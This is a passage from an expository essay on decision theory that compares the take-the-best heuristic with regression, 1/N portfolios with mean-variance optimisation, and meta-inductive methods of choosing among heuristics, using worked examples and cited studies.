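One such method is tallying, which counts the features each city has and picks the city with more. Dortmund and Düsseldorf have five each, so someone who tallies has to guess. Weighted tallying adds up the validities of the features instead. Dortmund gets 3.83 and Düsseldorf 3.92, so this method wrongly picks Düsseldorf. Düsseldorf scores higher because being a state capital and having a one-letter code together count for more than Dortmund's football team and place in the industrial belt.

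Multiple regression estimates each city's population from all the cues at once:

estimated population = w₀ + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₉c₉

Each c is 1 if the city has the feature and 0 if it does not. Regression finds the weights, w₀ to w₉, that minimize the sum of the squared differences between the estimated and actual populations. If two cues tend to occur together, as a state capital and a university might, their weights account for the overlap. Regression then picks the city with the higher estimate.

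In take-the-best, by contrast, later cues can never outweigh the cue that stopped the search. Gigerenzer and Goldstein note that this violates a form of the Archimedean condition, under which enough of one good can always make up for a lack of another. Such rules can still be treated mathematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions work that represents them numerically with a theory of expectations that drops the condition.

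### The contest over German cities

Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognised anywhere from none to all of the 83 cities, and who knew anywhere from none to all of the cue values for the cities they recognised. They simulated 500 people for every combination, and each one judged which city was larger in all 3,403 possible pairs. When a person recognised only one city in a pair, that city was the larger one about 80 per cent of the time, as it was for a group of Chicago students.

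The next table averages the results over every level of recognition. The scores are fairly low because some of the simulated people recognised few cities and had to guess often.

| Method | Correct with all cue values known | Correct over all levels of cue knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 69.1% | 65.8% |
| Weighted tallying | 69.3% | 65.8% |
| Multiple regression | 69.4% | 65.7% |
| Tallying | 69.1% | 65.6% |
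| Minimalist | 67.4% | 64.7% |
| Weighted linear model | 62.5% | 62.3% |
| Unit-weight linear model | 62.2% | 62.1% |

The first four methods scored almost the same, but take-the-best looked up only 5.9 cue values per pair on average, counting recognition as a cue, while the methods that combine cues always used all 20.

The near-tie between tallying and regression fits an older finding by the psychologist Robyn Dawes that the exact weights often make little difference to accuracy, as long as each cue counts in the right direction. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's result extends this to a rule that decides by a single cue.

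The two linear models at the bottom of the table subtract points for features that a city lacks, which the tallying methods do not. Most German cities lack most of the nine features, so a recognised city could score lower than an unrecognised one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein reran both models, making them choose the recognised city whenever only one city in a pair was recognised, and the whole deficit disappeared. The models had done badly because of how they handled recognition, not because of their weights.

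The minimalist rule works like take-the-best but looks up the cues in random order. Its judgements can therefore be intransitive, which defenders of the axioms regard as a basic fault. In this contest, it scored 1.1 percentage points less than the best methods and about 2.5 points more than the two linear models, which are transitive except when they guess. However, nobody in the simulation was trying to profit from the inconsistency, as the trader does in a money pump.

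The comparison with regression did not yet test prediction, because regression was tested on the same cities that were used to set its weights. To make regression as strong a competitor as possible, Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave it the actual populations of all 83 cities, including those that the simulated person did not recognise, and computed a separate set of weights for each person. An out-of-sample test uses only cases that played no part in setting a method's parameters, so it shows whether the weights also work for new cities.

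### Twenty environments

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran such a test. To the German cities they added 19 environments that varied in their number of objects and cues. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the averages over all twenty in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*. "Fitting" means judging the cases a method had learned from, and "prediction" means judging cases it had not seen.

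| Method | Cues used | Correct in fitting | Correct in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

(The tallying method here subtracts the cues against an object from the cues for it. When all the cue values are known, this always gives the same choice as counting only the cues in favour.)

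Regression ranks first in fitting, two points ahead of take-the-best. In prediction, it trails take-the-best by three points and also falls behind tallying, which does not estimate weights.

All the methods did worse on new cases. The three simple ones each lost four points, and regression lost nine. The simple methods still depend on the sample, since even tallying uses it to determine which way each cue points. Regression seems to have lost the other five points because it also estimates a weight for every cue.

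Take-the-best's three-point lead is an average over twenty environments, and regression may have won in several of them. It is therefore better to ask why the order changed than to treat 71 and 68 as fixed properties of the two methods.

### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a method learns from a random sample and then predicts a new case. With a different sample, it would make a somewhat different prediction. Averaged over all the samples it might have had, its squared error has three parts:

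expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the method's average prediction and the true average for cases of that kind. Variance measures how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Noise is the variation among the cases themselves, which no method can predict.

Suppose a grower has two apple trees. Apples from one tree weigh 150 g on average and apples from the other 160 g, and the weights within each tree have a variance of 400 g² (a standard deviation of 20 g). The grower does not know these figures, so he weighs a few apples from each tree to predict the weight of the next apple from each.

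He could use a separate average for each tree. With n apples from each tree, each average is unbiased and has a variance of 400/n. Or he could use one pooled average for both trees. The pooled average centres on 155 g, which is 5 g off for either tree, so its squared bias is 25. But it uses twice as many apples, so its variance is only 400/(2n).

| Apples per tree | Method | Error on the apples he weighed | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Error on new apples |
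|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Separate | 300 | 0 | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| 4 | Pooled | 375 | 25 | 50 | 400 | 475 |
| 8 | Separate | 350 | 0 | 50 | 400 | 450 |
| 8 | Pooled | 400 | 25 | 25 | 400 | 450 |
| 20 | Separate | 380 | 0 | 20 | 400 | 420 |
| 20 | Pooled | 415 | 25 | 10 | 400 | 435 |

With four apples from each tree, the separate averages fit the sample better but predict new apples worse, the same reversal as in the twenty environments. Each separate average is calculated from the four apples the grower happened to pick, so it fits them closely even if they were unusually heavy or light. Statisticians call this overfitting. With eight apples from each tree, the two methods predict equally well, and with twenty, the separate averages predict better.

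In *Ecological rationality and economics*, Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023) draw on Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) to explain why simple heuristics succeed. A simple model usually has more bias and less variance than a complex one, and it predicts better when the reduction in variance outweighs the added bias. Regression is the more complex model here. It estimates a weight for every cue, and each weight depends on how that cue overlaps with all the others, so a few unusual cities can change the weights a good deal. Take-the-best only has to learn which way each cue points and how the cues rank by validity.

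Take-the-best even ignores information that could improve its ranking of the cues. A computer could search the 362,880 possible orders of nine cues for the one that fits the sample best, or adjust each cue's validity for the cues that come before it. According to Todd and Gigerenzer, such refinements might make the rule slightly more accurate on the sample, but simpler orderings can be more accurate on new data.

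The formula above applies to squared errors in estimates, but the contests counted right and wrong choices. The formula's three parts do not simply add up for choices, because a poor estimate does no harm unless it puts the wrong city first. The explanation still implies that take-the-best should do best against complex methods when there is little data to learn from. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that it did. When the methods learned from a small sample of German cities, take-the-best nearly always compared the remaining cities more accurately than regression and two methods that required heavy computation.

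### When one cue is enough

Low variance would not help take-the-best much if deciding by one cue caused a large bias. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos describe three conditions, each sufficient on its own, under which deciding by one cue adds no bias relative to a linear rule that adds up weighted cues.

The first concerns the weights, which are noncompensatory if each one is greater than the sum of all the weights below it, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. Suppose the first cue that separates two objects has a weight of 4. The remaining cues can add at most 2 + 1 = 3 in favor of the other object, so looking them up can never change the decision. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the remaining cues could change it, because 3 + 2 is more than 4.

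One object dominates another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Munich dominates Bremen because it has every feature that Bremen has, and it has also been an exposition site and has a one-letter code. Any rule that counts each feature in a city's favour will choose Munich, whatever weights it uses.

Cumulative dominance is less strict. It compares running totals of the features each city has, counted from the cue with the heaviest weight to the one with the lightest. If one city's total is never behind and is ahead at some point, a linear rule will favour that city. Cologne and Düsseldorf differ on only two cues, since Cologne has a football team and Düsseldorf is a state capital. If the football cue has the greater weight, Cologne's total goes ahead first and Düsseldorf's can only draw level. The linear rule then chooses Cologne, however much greater that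 weight is.

Dortmund and Düsseldorf do not meet this condition. With the cues in order of validity, Dortmund leads after the football cue, but Düsseldorf overtakes it once the state capital and number-plate cues are counted. The city a linear rule picks therefore depends on the exact weights, which is why weighted tallying disagreed with take-the-best.

Özgür Şimşek, a computer scientist, looked for these three conditions in 51 natural data sets in 2013 and, according to Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, found all of them to be very common. In the median data set, a rule that decides by the first cue that separates the options did as well as multiple regression in about 90 per cent of cases.

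That leaves about one case in ten, in the median data set, where using one cue could introduce a bias, and half of the data sets presumably had more. The conditions guarantee only that the one-cue rule agrees with the linear rule, so if the linear rule is wrong about a pair, the one-cue rule will be wrong too.

The German cities also show that the conditions are not necessary for success. Todd and colleagues say that take-the-best suits environments where cue validities decline rapidly. In the German table the validities decline slowly, starting at 1.00, 0.91, 0.87 and 0.78, and if used as weights they would be far from noncompensatory. Take-the-best still matched the other methods. Gigerenzer and Goldstein considered whether the cues were so redundant that one could replace the rest, but the average absolute correlation between two cues was only 0.19. They left open which features of the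 environment explained take-the-best's success.

Part of the answer may be that many pairs satisfy one of the other two conditions even when the weights fail the first. A researcher can check this by counting such pairs. It is harder to choose a rule before having any data on the weights.

### Stronger rivals

Ordinary regression is a rather weak benchmark when samples are small, and statisticians have many methods designed to overfit less. In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues therefore compared take-the-best with other kinds of learning method, including a three-layer neural network. Take-the-best did well but not noticeably better than the others, and the researchers saw no strong reason to prefer it as an account of how people think. They also argued that probability theory still has a role even when a rule does not use it, because it can explain why the rule works.

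Hutchinson and Gigerenzer cite the same simulations in favour of take-the-best, and say that the pattern resembled their own result with small samples. The two readings are compatible, because a method can lead when there are few cases to learn from, lose its lead as cases accumulate, and come out about even overall. A tie supports take-the-best as a simple rule, since one cue does as well as a neural network, but it does not show that take-the-best is more accurate.

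The programme's own research contains a similar result. Todd and Gigerenzer report that the simple heuristics performed "nearly as well" as far more sophisticated Bayesian methods, which implies that the Bayesian methods did slightly better.

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love raised a more fundamental objection. A Bayesian regression starts with a prior, which expresses how plausible different weights are before the data come in, and revises it using the sample. If the prior is very weak, the sample determines the weights and the result is ordinary regression. Parpart and her colleagues proved that as the prior becomes infinitely strong, the model's choices approach those of tallying or take-the-best, depending on the kind of prior. The prior that leads to take-the-best suppresses the sample's information about correlations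 between cues but keeps its information about each cue's validity.

Regression and the heuristics are therefore opposite ends of a continuum. In all the simulations, models between the two ends predicted best. The researchers concluded that giving information less weight is better than discarding it, and that heuristics succeed because their built-in assumptions roughly match the environment.

In the apple example, a compromise between the pooled and separate averages can predict better than either. Suppose the grower has weighed four apples from each tree, and his prediction for each tree is the pooled average moved a third of the way towards that tree's own average. His expected squared error is then about 467, compared with 475 for the pooled average and 500 for the separate ones. The pooled average did well because the trees were similar, which supports the point about assumptions. If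 their averages had been 60 g apart, its squared bias would have been 900, and its expected error would have been much larger than that of the separate averages.

A rough guess at the right amount would be enough for the grower, because with these figures any move of less than two thirds of the way improves on the pooled average. This weakens, but does not remove, the objection a defender of the heuristics can make that the grower does not know a third is the right amount, since that depends on the true difference between the trees.

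A better reply from Gigerenzer's group is that accuracy was never its only aim. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos explain that the programme's heuristics are also meant to describe the steps people take to decide and to predict what they will choose. People can carry out take-the-best in their heads, whereas a regression with a carefully tuned prior is a much less plausible description of what they do. This reply defends take-the-best as psychology and practical advice, but does not restore its place in a ranking by accuracy alone.

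The mathematical connection does not undermine the programme either. *Building the Theory of Ecological Rationality* (Todd and Brighton, 2015) had already described how to construct heuristics by simplifying a complex model and adding bias. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, who favour the programme, cite 2021 work by Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues in which heuristics compared well with machine-learning methods, in some cases even with large amounts of data. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that complex methods always win once they have enough data, but they are consistent with Parpart's analysis, because a strong prior that is nearly right can remain useful for a long time as data accumulate.

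A different complaint is that take-the-best only looks cheap because someone else has already ordered the cues. Working out the validity of nine cues over all 3,403 pairs of German cities takes 30,627 comparisons. Todd and Gigerenzer acknowledge a similar cost in a medical example. Leo Breiman and his colleagues, who were statisticians, built a decision tree for classifying heart-attack patients with at most three questions:

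- If the patient's systolic blood pressure has fallen below 91, the risk is high.
- Otherwise, if the patient is under 62.5 years old, the risk is low.
- Otherwise, the risk is high if the patient has sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat, and low if not.

The tree was more accurate than some statistical methods that used up to 19 variables. A doctor can apply it in moments, but building such a tree can require a lot of computation.

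The minimalist rule uses the cues in random order, so comparing it with take-the-best gives an idea of how much the ordering helps. Over the twenty environments, the minimalist rule scored 65 per cent in prediction and take-the-best scored 71. This six-point gap is twice the lead that take-the-best had over regression, so any estimate of the effort take-the-best requires should include the work of ordering the cues. But the cues only have to be ordered once, because every later decision can use the same order.

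### How the contest produced a ranking

Keeney and Raiffa had judged this kind of rule by how reasonable it looked. Gigerenzer and Goldstein could judge it by its results because every method in their contest was precise enough to run on a computer. To avoid choosing all the competing methods themselves, they asked colleagues in statistics and economics for methods that would beat take-the-best, and took the five competitors from the suggestions. The later work with neural networks and Bayesian models shows that this still left out some strong competitors.

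Gigerenzer and Goldstein announced that the winner would be the method with the highest proportion of correct answers in the shortest time, but they gave no exact rule for combining accuracy and speed into a common score. Take-the-best and weighted tallying tied on accuracy at 65.8 per cent, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave the victory to take-the-best because it looked up fewer cues. Someone with plenty of time could fairly call the result a draw. In the twenty environments, take-the-best was ahead on accuracy as well, so ranking it first did not require weighing speed against accuracy.

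Testing on new cases changed the ranking of the methods, and so did changing the order of the questions. In an early version of the test, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the largest German city with every other city, then the second largest, and so on. A rule called take-the-last, which begins with whichever cue settled the previous question, beat all the other methods by about ten percentage points. It benefited from this order because the larger city stayed the same through a long run of questions, so a cue that had just favoured it would probably do so again. When they put the pairs in random order, the advantage vanished, and take-the-last finished slightly behind the minimalist rule.

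Finally, Gigerenzer's group and its critics could explain why a method won and so predict where it should win next. Take-the-best should do better where samples are small and the first cue that distinguishes the options usually agrees with the weighted sum of all the cues. Regression should do better where there are many cases to learn from and several cues of similar weight often point against the most valid one. Testing these predictions would require a fair set of environments, which is itself difficult to choose.

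## Equal division of money against optimised portfolios

The contests over German cities scored answers only as right or wrong, so every mistake counted equally. But decision theories recommend acts, and people who act care how much they gain or lose. Investment contests come closer to measuring this, because every strategy leaves the investor with a sum of money. One of the oldest strategies comes from the Babylonian Talmud, in which a rabbi advises keeping a third of one's wealth in land, a third in merchandise and a third ready to hand. This is an example of what economists call the 1/N rule, which divides money equally among the N assets available.

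Gigerenzer likes to tell a story about Harry Markowitz, who won the Nobel prize in economics for a mathematical method of dividing money among assets but split his own retirement savings equally. Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, repeats Markowitz's explanation that he would have felt stupid if shares had soared while he owned none, and just as stupid if they had crashed with all his money in them. This gives someone who fears regret a reason to divide money equally, but it isn't evidence that equal division performs well.

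### What the optimiser needs to know

Markowitz's method, which he published in 1952, is mean-variance optimisation. The investor chooses the portfolio that maximises

expected return − (γ/2) × variance of return

where γ measures how much she dislikes risk. To find it, she needs the expected return and variance of every asset and the correlation between every pair. With 50 assets that comes to 50 expected returns, 50 variances and 1,225 correlations. The 1/N rule uses none of them.

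For two assets with the same volatility (the standard deviation of their returns), the solution is short. Let m₁ and m₂ be their expected returns above that of a safe investment, and r the correlation between them. The best share of the money to put in the first asset is

w₁ = (m₁ − r × m₂) / [(1 − r) × (m₁ + m₂)]

and the rest goes in the second. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, an early draft of the best-known study of the rule, use an example in which both assets have an expected return of 8 per cent a year, a volatility of 20 per cent and a correlation of 0.99. The assets are equally good, so the right answer is half in each. But suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9 per cent. The formula then tells her to put 635 per cent of her money in the first asset and −535 per cent in the second. With €100, she would have to borrow €535 worth of the second asset,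 sell it (a short sale), and put the proceeds and her own money into the first.

She would expect this portfolio to return 14.4 per cent, but it would return 8 per cent on average, like any other mixture of the two. Its volatility would be about 26 per cent, compared with just under 20 per cent for equal shares.

An ordinary estimation error is enough to produce such a portfolio. With these figures, ten years of data would show a gap of at least one percentage point between the average annual returns of the two identical assets about a quarter of the time. The optimiser treats that gap as real, and because the assets move almost together, buying a huge amount of one and shorting the other appears to carry little risk.

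### Fourteen models and seven data sets

*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 1/N with 14 models on seven sets of monthly returns. The data included sectors of the American stock market, national share indexes, and American shares grouped by company size and by the ratio of book value to market price. One model was the plain version of Markowitz's method, which treats past averages as the true values. Most of the others were designed to limit the damage from bad estimates. They pulled the estimated returns towards a common value, ignored estimated returns and only minimised risk, banned short sales, or blended two portfolios.

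For the main results, the researchers used data from the previous 120 months for each model that needed estimates. They recorded how its portfolio did in the following month, then moved the window forward by one month and repeated this, so every recorded return was an out-of-sample test. The historical returns were the same whichever model they tested, as the cities' populations had been.

They used three measures:

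- The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by its standard deviation.
- The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return that the investor would accept in place of the risky portfolio. It equals the average return minus γ/2 times the variance, and the main results set γ at 1.
- Turnover is the share of the portfolio that the investor has to trade each month, which matters because trading costs money.

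None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of the three. The next table gives monthly Sharpe ratios from the 2006 draft for three of the data sets, with the plain version of Markowitz's method in the middle columns. (Some out-of-sample figures changed before publication.)

| Data set | Mean-variance, fitted to the whole record | Mean-variance, out of sample | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|
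| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International share indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| American shares by size and value, four-factor version | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

With hindsight, the optimiser would have earned two or three times as much per unit of risk as 1/N in the first and last rows. Out of sample, it did worse than 1/N in all three rows. Its weights had become extreme, ranging from about −3.8 million per cent to almost +1 million per cent on a set of industry portfolios.

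Although no optimising model was consistently better than 1/N, three finished ahead of it on the Sharpe ratio when DeMiguel and colleagues ranked the strategies across the data sets in the draft. All three used estimates of risk but not of returns. One blended 1/N with the portfolio of lowest estimated risk, and another gave every asset at least half of its equal share, so compromises did well here too. 1/N came first on certainty-equivalent return and second on turnover, behind holding the whole market, which requires no trading. These rankings did not account for the size of the gaps, many of which were too small to distinguish from chance.

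Two reasonable scores can rank the same portfolios differently because they adjust for risk differently. Suppose one portfolio earns 0.8 per cent a month above the safe return with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and another earns 0.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent. The second has the better Sharpe ratio, 0.20 against 0.16. But an investor with risk aversion γ = 1 would value the first at about 0.68 per cent a month and the second at about 0.47. She would prefer the second only if her γ were above 3.2. Anyone who ranks decision theories by the money they earn also has to decide how to value risk before naming a winner.

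### How many months of data

The optimiser's advantage depends on how much better the best possible portfolio is than equal shares, and its handicap depends on how much it has to estimate. DeMiguel and colleagues worked out when the two balance. Let S be the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio, s that of 1/N, and M the number of months of data. If the investor knows all the variances and correlations and has to estimate only the expected returns, the plain optimiser does better on average when

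S² − s² > N/M

The left side is the gain from perfect knowledge, and the right side is the loss from estimation error, which grows with the number of assets and shrinks as more months of data are used. They took S = 0.15 and s = 0.12 as typical of the American stock market. With 25 assets, the formula requires 25/0.0081, or about 3,090 months. Estimating the risks as well requires even more months, and the table gives their figures for that more realistic case.

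| Best possible Sharpe ratio | Sharpe ratio of 1/N | Months needed with 25 assets | Months needed with 50 assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | over 200 | about 600 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | about 1,000 | about 2,000 |
| 0.15 | 0.08 | over 1,600 | over 3,200 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | over 3,000 | over 6,000 |

Investors typically use 60 or 120 months of data to optimise a portfolio. Gigerenzer's book *Risk Savvy* popularised the estimate that an optimiser would need about 500 years of data to beat equal division across 50 funds.

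That number is much less reliable than it seems. It applies to the plain optimiser, the weakest of the rivals, and assumes that returns follow the same pattern for five centuries. It is also very sensitive to the gap between S and s. The requirement rose to 158,043 months, or about 13,000 years, in one of the researchers' simulated markets, where equal shares of 50 assets were almost as good as the best possible portfolio.

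The simulations show more clearly when each method should win. With ten assets in an ordinary simulated market, 360 months of data were too few for the plain optimiser to beat 1/N, though 6,000 were enough. The researchers then made each asset's price much more erratic in ways unrelated to the rest of the market. The best possible Sharpe ratio stayed at 0.148, but that of 1/N fell from 0.136 to 0.084, and 360 months were then enough for the optimiser to beat it. They concluded that optimisation is likely to win when the data cover a long period, the assets are few, and the best portfolio is much better than equal shares. An investor can judge the first two conditions in advance. The third is harder to judge, because it requires the same good estimates that optimisation needs.

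### The argument over fair rivals

Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, replied that the optimiser had done worse because it was given bad forecasts. Collins repeats their example from February 2009, during the financial crisis. Over the previous 60 months American shares had returned −5.66 per cent and a major bond index about 3 per cent. Extrapolating from those months means assuming that shares will lose money indefinitely, which no sensible investor would believe. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer histories, or made up plausible expected returns, optimised portfolios usually beat equal division out of sample.

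DeMiguel and colleagues partly anticipated this. They tried keeping all the earlier months instead of dropping the oldest, and the optimisers improved only slightly, so a somewhat longer record does not seem to be enough. Using plausible made-up returns is a more interesting suggestion, because it replaces estimation with prior judgement, much as a strong prior does in Bayesian regression. It is a fair rival as long as the investor fixes the assumptions before seeing the results, but an analyst who chooses them in 2010 already knows how shares did in the twentieth century.

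The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. DeMiguel and colleagues also attributed most of the optimised portfolios' poor performance to estimated returns, and the optimisers that did best in their tests didn't use those estimates. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025), restating their case in a note also titled *In Defense of Optimization*, object that equal weighting implies that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless. Two of the three work for State Street, a financial firm, so they have some commercial interest in the question. But the success of 1/N requires only that people's errors in using the available information did more harm than the information did good.

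Later researchers have built optimised portfolios that compete better with 1/N. Curran, O'Sullivan and Zalla (2020) built theirs without using expected returns, testing 14 ways of forecasting risk on six data sets, and their portfolios often beat 1/N. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that investors with modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising, even after trading costs. The dispute then becomes whether investors have such ability, which Collins doubts.

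Others suspect that optimised portfolios appear to beat 1/N because of selective testing. If someone tries 23 strategies that are no better than 1/N, and each has an independent one-in-twenty chance of looking significantly better, at least one will do so about 69 per cent of the time. Real strategies resemble one another, which lowers the figure but does not remove the problem. CXO Advisory, an investment research site, summarises a comparison of 23 strategies on data up to 2014. The best strategy usually beat 1/N by a wide margin, but which strategy was best varied between data sets. After the researchers corrected for the number of strategies tried and charged 0.05 per cent for each trade, only a few still beat 1/N.

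The choice of data can favour either side. According to Collins, Valeriy Zakamulin argued in 2017 that optimised portfolios look good partly because researchers keep using data in which the less volatile shares happened to do unusually well. Equal division may also have benefited from luck if small companies did well in the data, because it gives them more weight than they have in the market. DeMiguel and colleagues checked this with simulated returns that contained no small-company effect, and equal division remained hard to beat.

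In a working paper, Bowei Li tested 1/N and 13 optimising rules on 6,000 sampled data sets instead of a handful. He found that the correlations among the assets helped to predict whether 1/N or an optimising rule would do better, and that an investor who used them to switch between the two kinds of rule did better than one who stuck to either. This result fits ecological rationality better than a single overall winner would.

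Gelmini and Uberti's *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (2024) repeated the 2009 study with 20 more years of data and found 1/N still hard to beat when the estimates came from short periods and trading was costly. The original result has therefore held up under roughly its original conditions, but it does not extend to every optimiser. DeMiguel and colleagues had said from the start that they were using 1/N as a benchmark and not recommending it.

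### The ideal theory and the procedure as run

If an investor knows the true expected returns, variances and correlations, no portfolio can beat the mean-variance one on the Sharpe ratio. The contests don't bear on this theorem, because they tested the theory combined with a way of estimating those values from a limited record. The same theory can rank first with the true values and near the bottom with estimates, so anyone who ranks theories by results must say whether the theory was tested alone or with an estimation method.

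Comparisons of CDT and EDT have the same ambiguity, because both theories take the agent's probabilities as given. A researcher can give each agent the correct probabilities and compare the theories alone, or make the agents learn from experience and compare complete procedures. A CDT agent has to learn what its acts cause, while an EDT agent has to learn which outcomes go with its acts. If causes are harder to learn from the same experience, CDT could do worse than EDT in the second comparison in an environment where it would match or beat EDT in the first. The philosopher Preston Greene makes a similar distinction between idealised and non-idealised tests of decision theories.

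Running a procedure also forces people to settle details that a theory leaves open. Even 1/N doesn't specify what to count. An investor who can buy three share funds and two bond funds will put 60 per cent in shares if she counts funds, and 50 per cent if she counts kinds of asset. As Collins points out, the people who chose N in most of these studies knew a good deal about investment. An ordinary saver who picks her own list of assets might do worse with the same rule.

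A defender of expected utility can say that the theory does not require anyone to treat estimates as facts. An investor who is unsure of the returns should average over what they might be, and if her data are poor enough, this may lead her to something close to equal shares. DeMiguel and colleagues note that an optimiser would choose 1/N under a particular assumption about how the assets' expected returns relate to their risks. The defender is right about what the theory requires, but the contest included Bayesian models meant to allow for such uncertainty, and they did little better than the plain optimiser. The draft attributes one model's failure to its continued heavy reliance on past averages. The defender can answer that a better prior would have won. But if he may choose the prior after seeing which portfolio did best, no result could count against the theory.

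## Choosing a heuristic when the environment changes

An investor who knew which markets suit equal division and which suit an optimiser would have to work out which kind she was in, and the market could then change. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2014), in *Cognitive success*, sees this as a general difficulty for ecological rationality. People keep moving between environments, so heuristics that win only in particular environments are of little use without a way to choose the right one. Psychologists call this choice the strategy selection problem.

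### Reading the environment

In 2012 Todd and Gigerenzer published a list of rules for matching heuristics to environments. One rule is to use the recognition heuristic wherever its validity is above 0.5. Schurz objects that people learn the validity only in retrospect, and that anyone who has a better method should use that instead. People could estimate the validity from a fair sample of past cases, but the estimate would apply only to environments like the one sampled.

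Another rule recommends take-the-best when cues are redundant (they tend to agree) and their validities vary widely. Jörg Rieskamp and Anja Dieckmann found some support for the redundancy condition. Weighting the cues tended to do better when redundancy was low. When it was high, take-the-best did better after small samples and at least as well after large ones. But Schurz and his colleague Paul Thorn constructed exceptions in both directions.

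Some features of an environment, such as the number of observations available, are easier to judge than others. *Cognitive Success* (Schurz and Hertwig 2019) describes a tournament in which strategies sampled outcomes from two lotteries and then chose one. It covered 20 kinds of environment, with 6,000 choices in each. A strategy scored 100 if it always chose the lottery with the higher expected value and 0 if it always chose the lower. One heuristic ignored probabilities and compared the plain averages of the possible outcomes. After five draws from each lottery, it scored 93.1, against 94.0 for a strategy that estimated expected values from the same draws. After 50 draws, the scores were 93.7 and 99.3. A person can count her draws, so in environments like these she can tell roughly how much she would lose by ignoring probabilities.

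Where no such cue is available, people can learn from feedback. Rieskamp and Philipp Otto proposed that they learn by reinforcement, so a person becomes more likely to use a strategy after it has worked well. The drawback is that after the environment changes, she will keep favouring the old strategy until it has produced enough bad results.

Schurz argues that we cannot solve the problem by completing Todd and Gigerenzer's list either, because a complete list is impossible. It would name the best method for every environment, so "use whatever the list recommends" would be a single method that is best everywhere. But according to results in learning theory, no prediction method is the best of all possible methods in every environment.

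### The cost of building a toolbox

Gigerenzer's group calls a person's stock of heuristics an adaptive toolbox and relies partly on evolution to explain how people came to have good heuristics. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) object in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* that this only moves a difficulty from the mind to evolution.

The difficulty is computational intractability. A problem is intractable, roughly, if every general procedure for solving it needs an astronomical amount of computation on all but small cases. Choosing the act with the highest expected utility is intractable, which is one reason to prefer heuristics, since each is easy to run. But a toolbox of heuristics must first be assembled. Rich and colleagues prove that it is also intractable to find, given a situation and a set of building blocks for heuristics, a toolbox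 that is fast, frugal and good enough for situations of that kind.

Twenty building blocks allow about a million selections, and 60 allow more than 10¹⁸. These numbers alone do not prove intractability, because a procedure may not need to check every possibility, just as sorting a list of names does not require trying every order. The proof is needed to show that no shortcut works in general, given the standard assumptions of computer science. Rich and colleagues also found that evolution could tractably produce the classical maximiser, even though the maximiser's own task is intractable.

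*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (2021) extends the objection. Guaranteeing even minimally rational behaviour through adaptation would take astronomical resources, and several plausible extra assumptions do not remove the problem.

These results concern whether evolution is guaranteed to produce good heuristics for every possible environment. It may still have produced good ones for the environments our ancestors happened to live in, and Rich and colleagues accept that we rarely know how evolution actually proceeded. Their argument does show that "evolution built it" is not yet an explanation, but it is a much weaker objection when someone already has a few methods and only needs to choose among them.

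### Weighting methods by their record

Schurz proposes making that choice by meta-induction, which means using the past success of prediction methods to decide how far to rely on each. He developed it in response to David Hume's problem of induction, which is how to justify any inference from past to future.

Thorn and Schurz, in *Attractivity Weighting*, describe the version that gives their paper its title. In each round, every available method predicts a number between 0 and 1, the agent makes its own prediction, and then everyone learns the true value. A prediction scores 1 minus its distance from the truth. Let s(m) be the average score of method m so far, and s(agent) the agent's own average. The attractivity of the method is

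a(m) = s(m) − s(agent), or 0 if that is negative

Writing p(m) for the method's next prediction, the agent predicts

Σ a(m) × p(m) ÷ Σ a(m)

It averages the predictions of the methods that are ahead of it, giving more weight to those further ahead. It predicts 0.5 in the first round. In later rounds, if no method is ahead of it, it copies the one with the best record.

Suppose the agent has averaged 0.60, and three methods have averaged 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55. Their attractivities are 0.20, 0.10 and 0. If they now predict 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the agent predicts (0.20 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.3) ÷ 0.30 = 0.7.

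With k methods and n rounds, the agent's average score can never fall further below that of the best method than

√(k/n)

With three methods, the agent is at most 0.1 behind after 300 rounds and 0.01 behind after 30,000. If there are as many methods as rounds, the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing.

To prove the bound, let each method's lead be its total score minus the agent's. An averaged prediction scores at least as well as the average of the scores of the predictions in it. So if the agent weights each leading method's prediction in proportion to its lead, the leading methods' average gain on the agent, under the same weights, cannot be positive in any round. Since a lead also changes by at most 1 per round, the sum of the squares of the positive leads grows by at most k per round and is at most kn after n rounds. No lead can therefore exceed √(kn), and dividing by n gives the bound.

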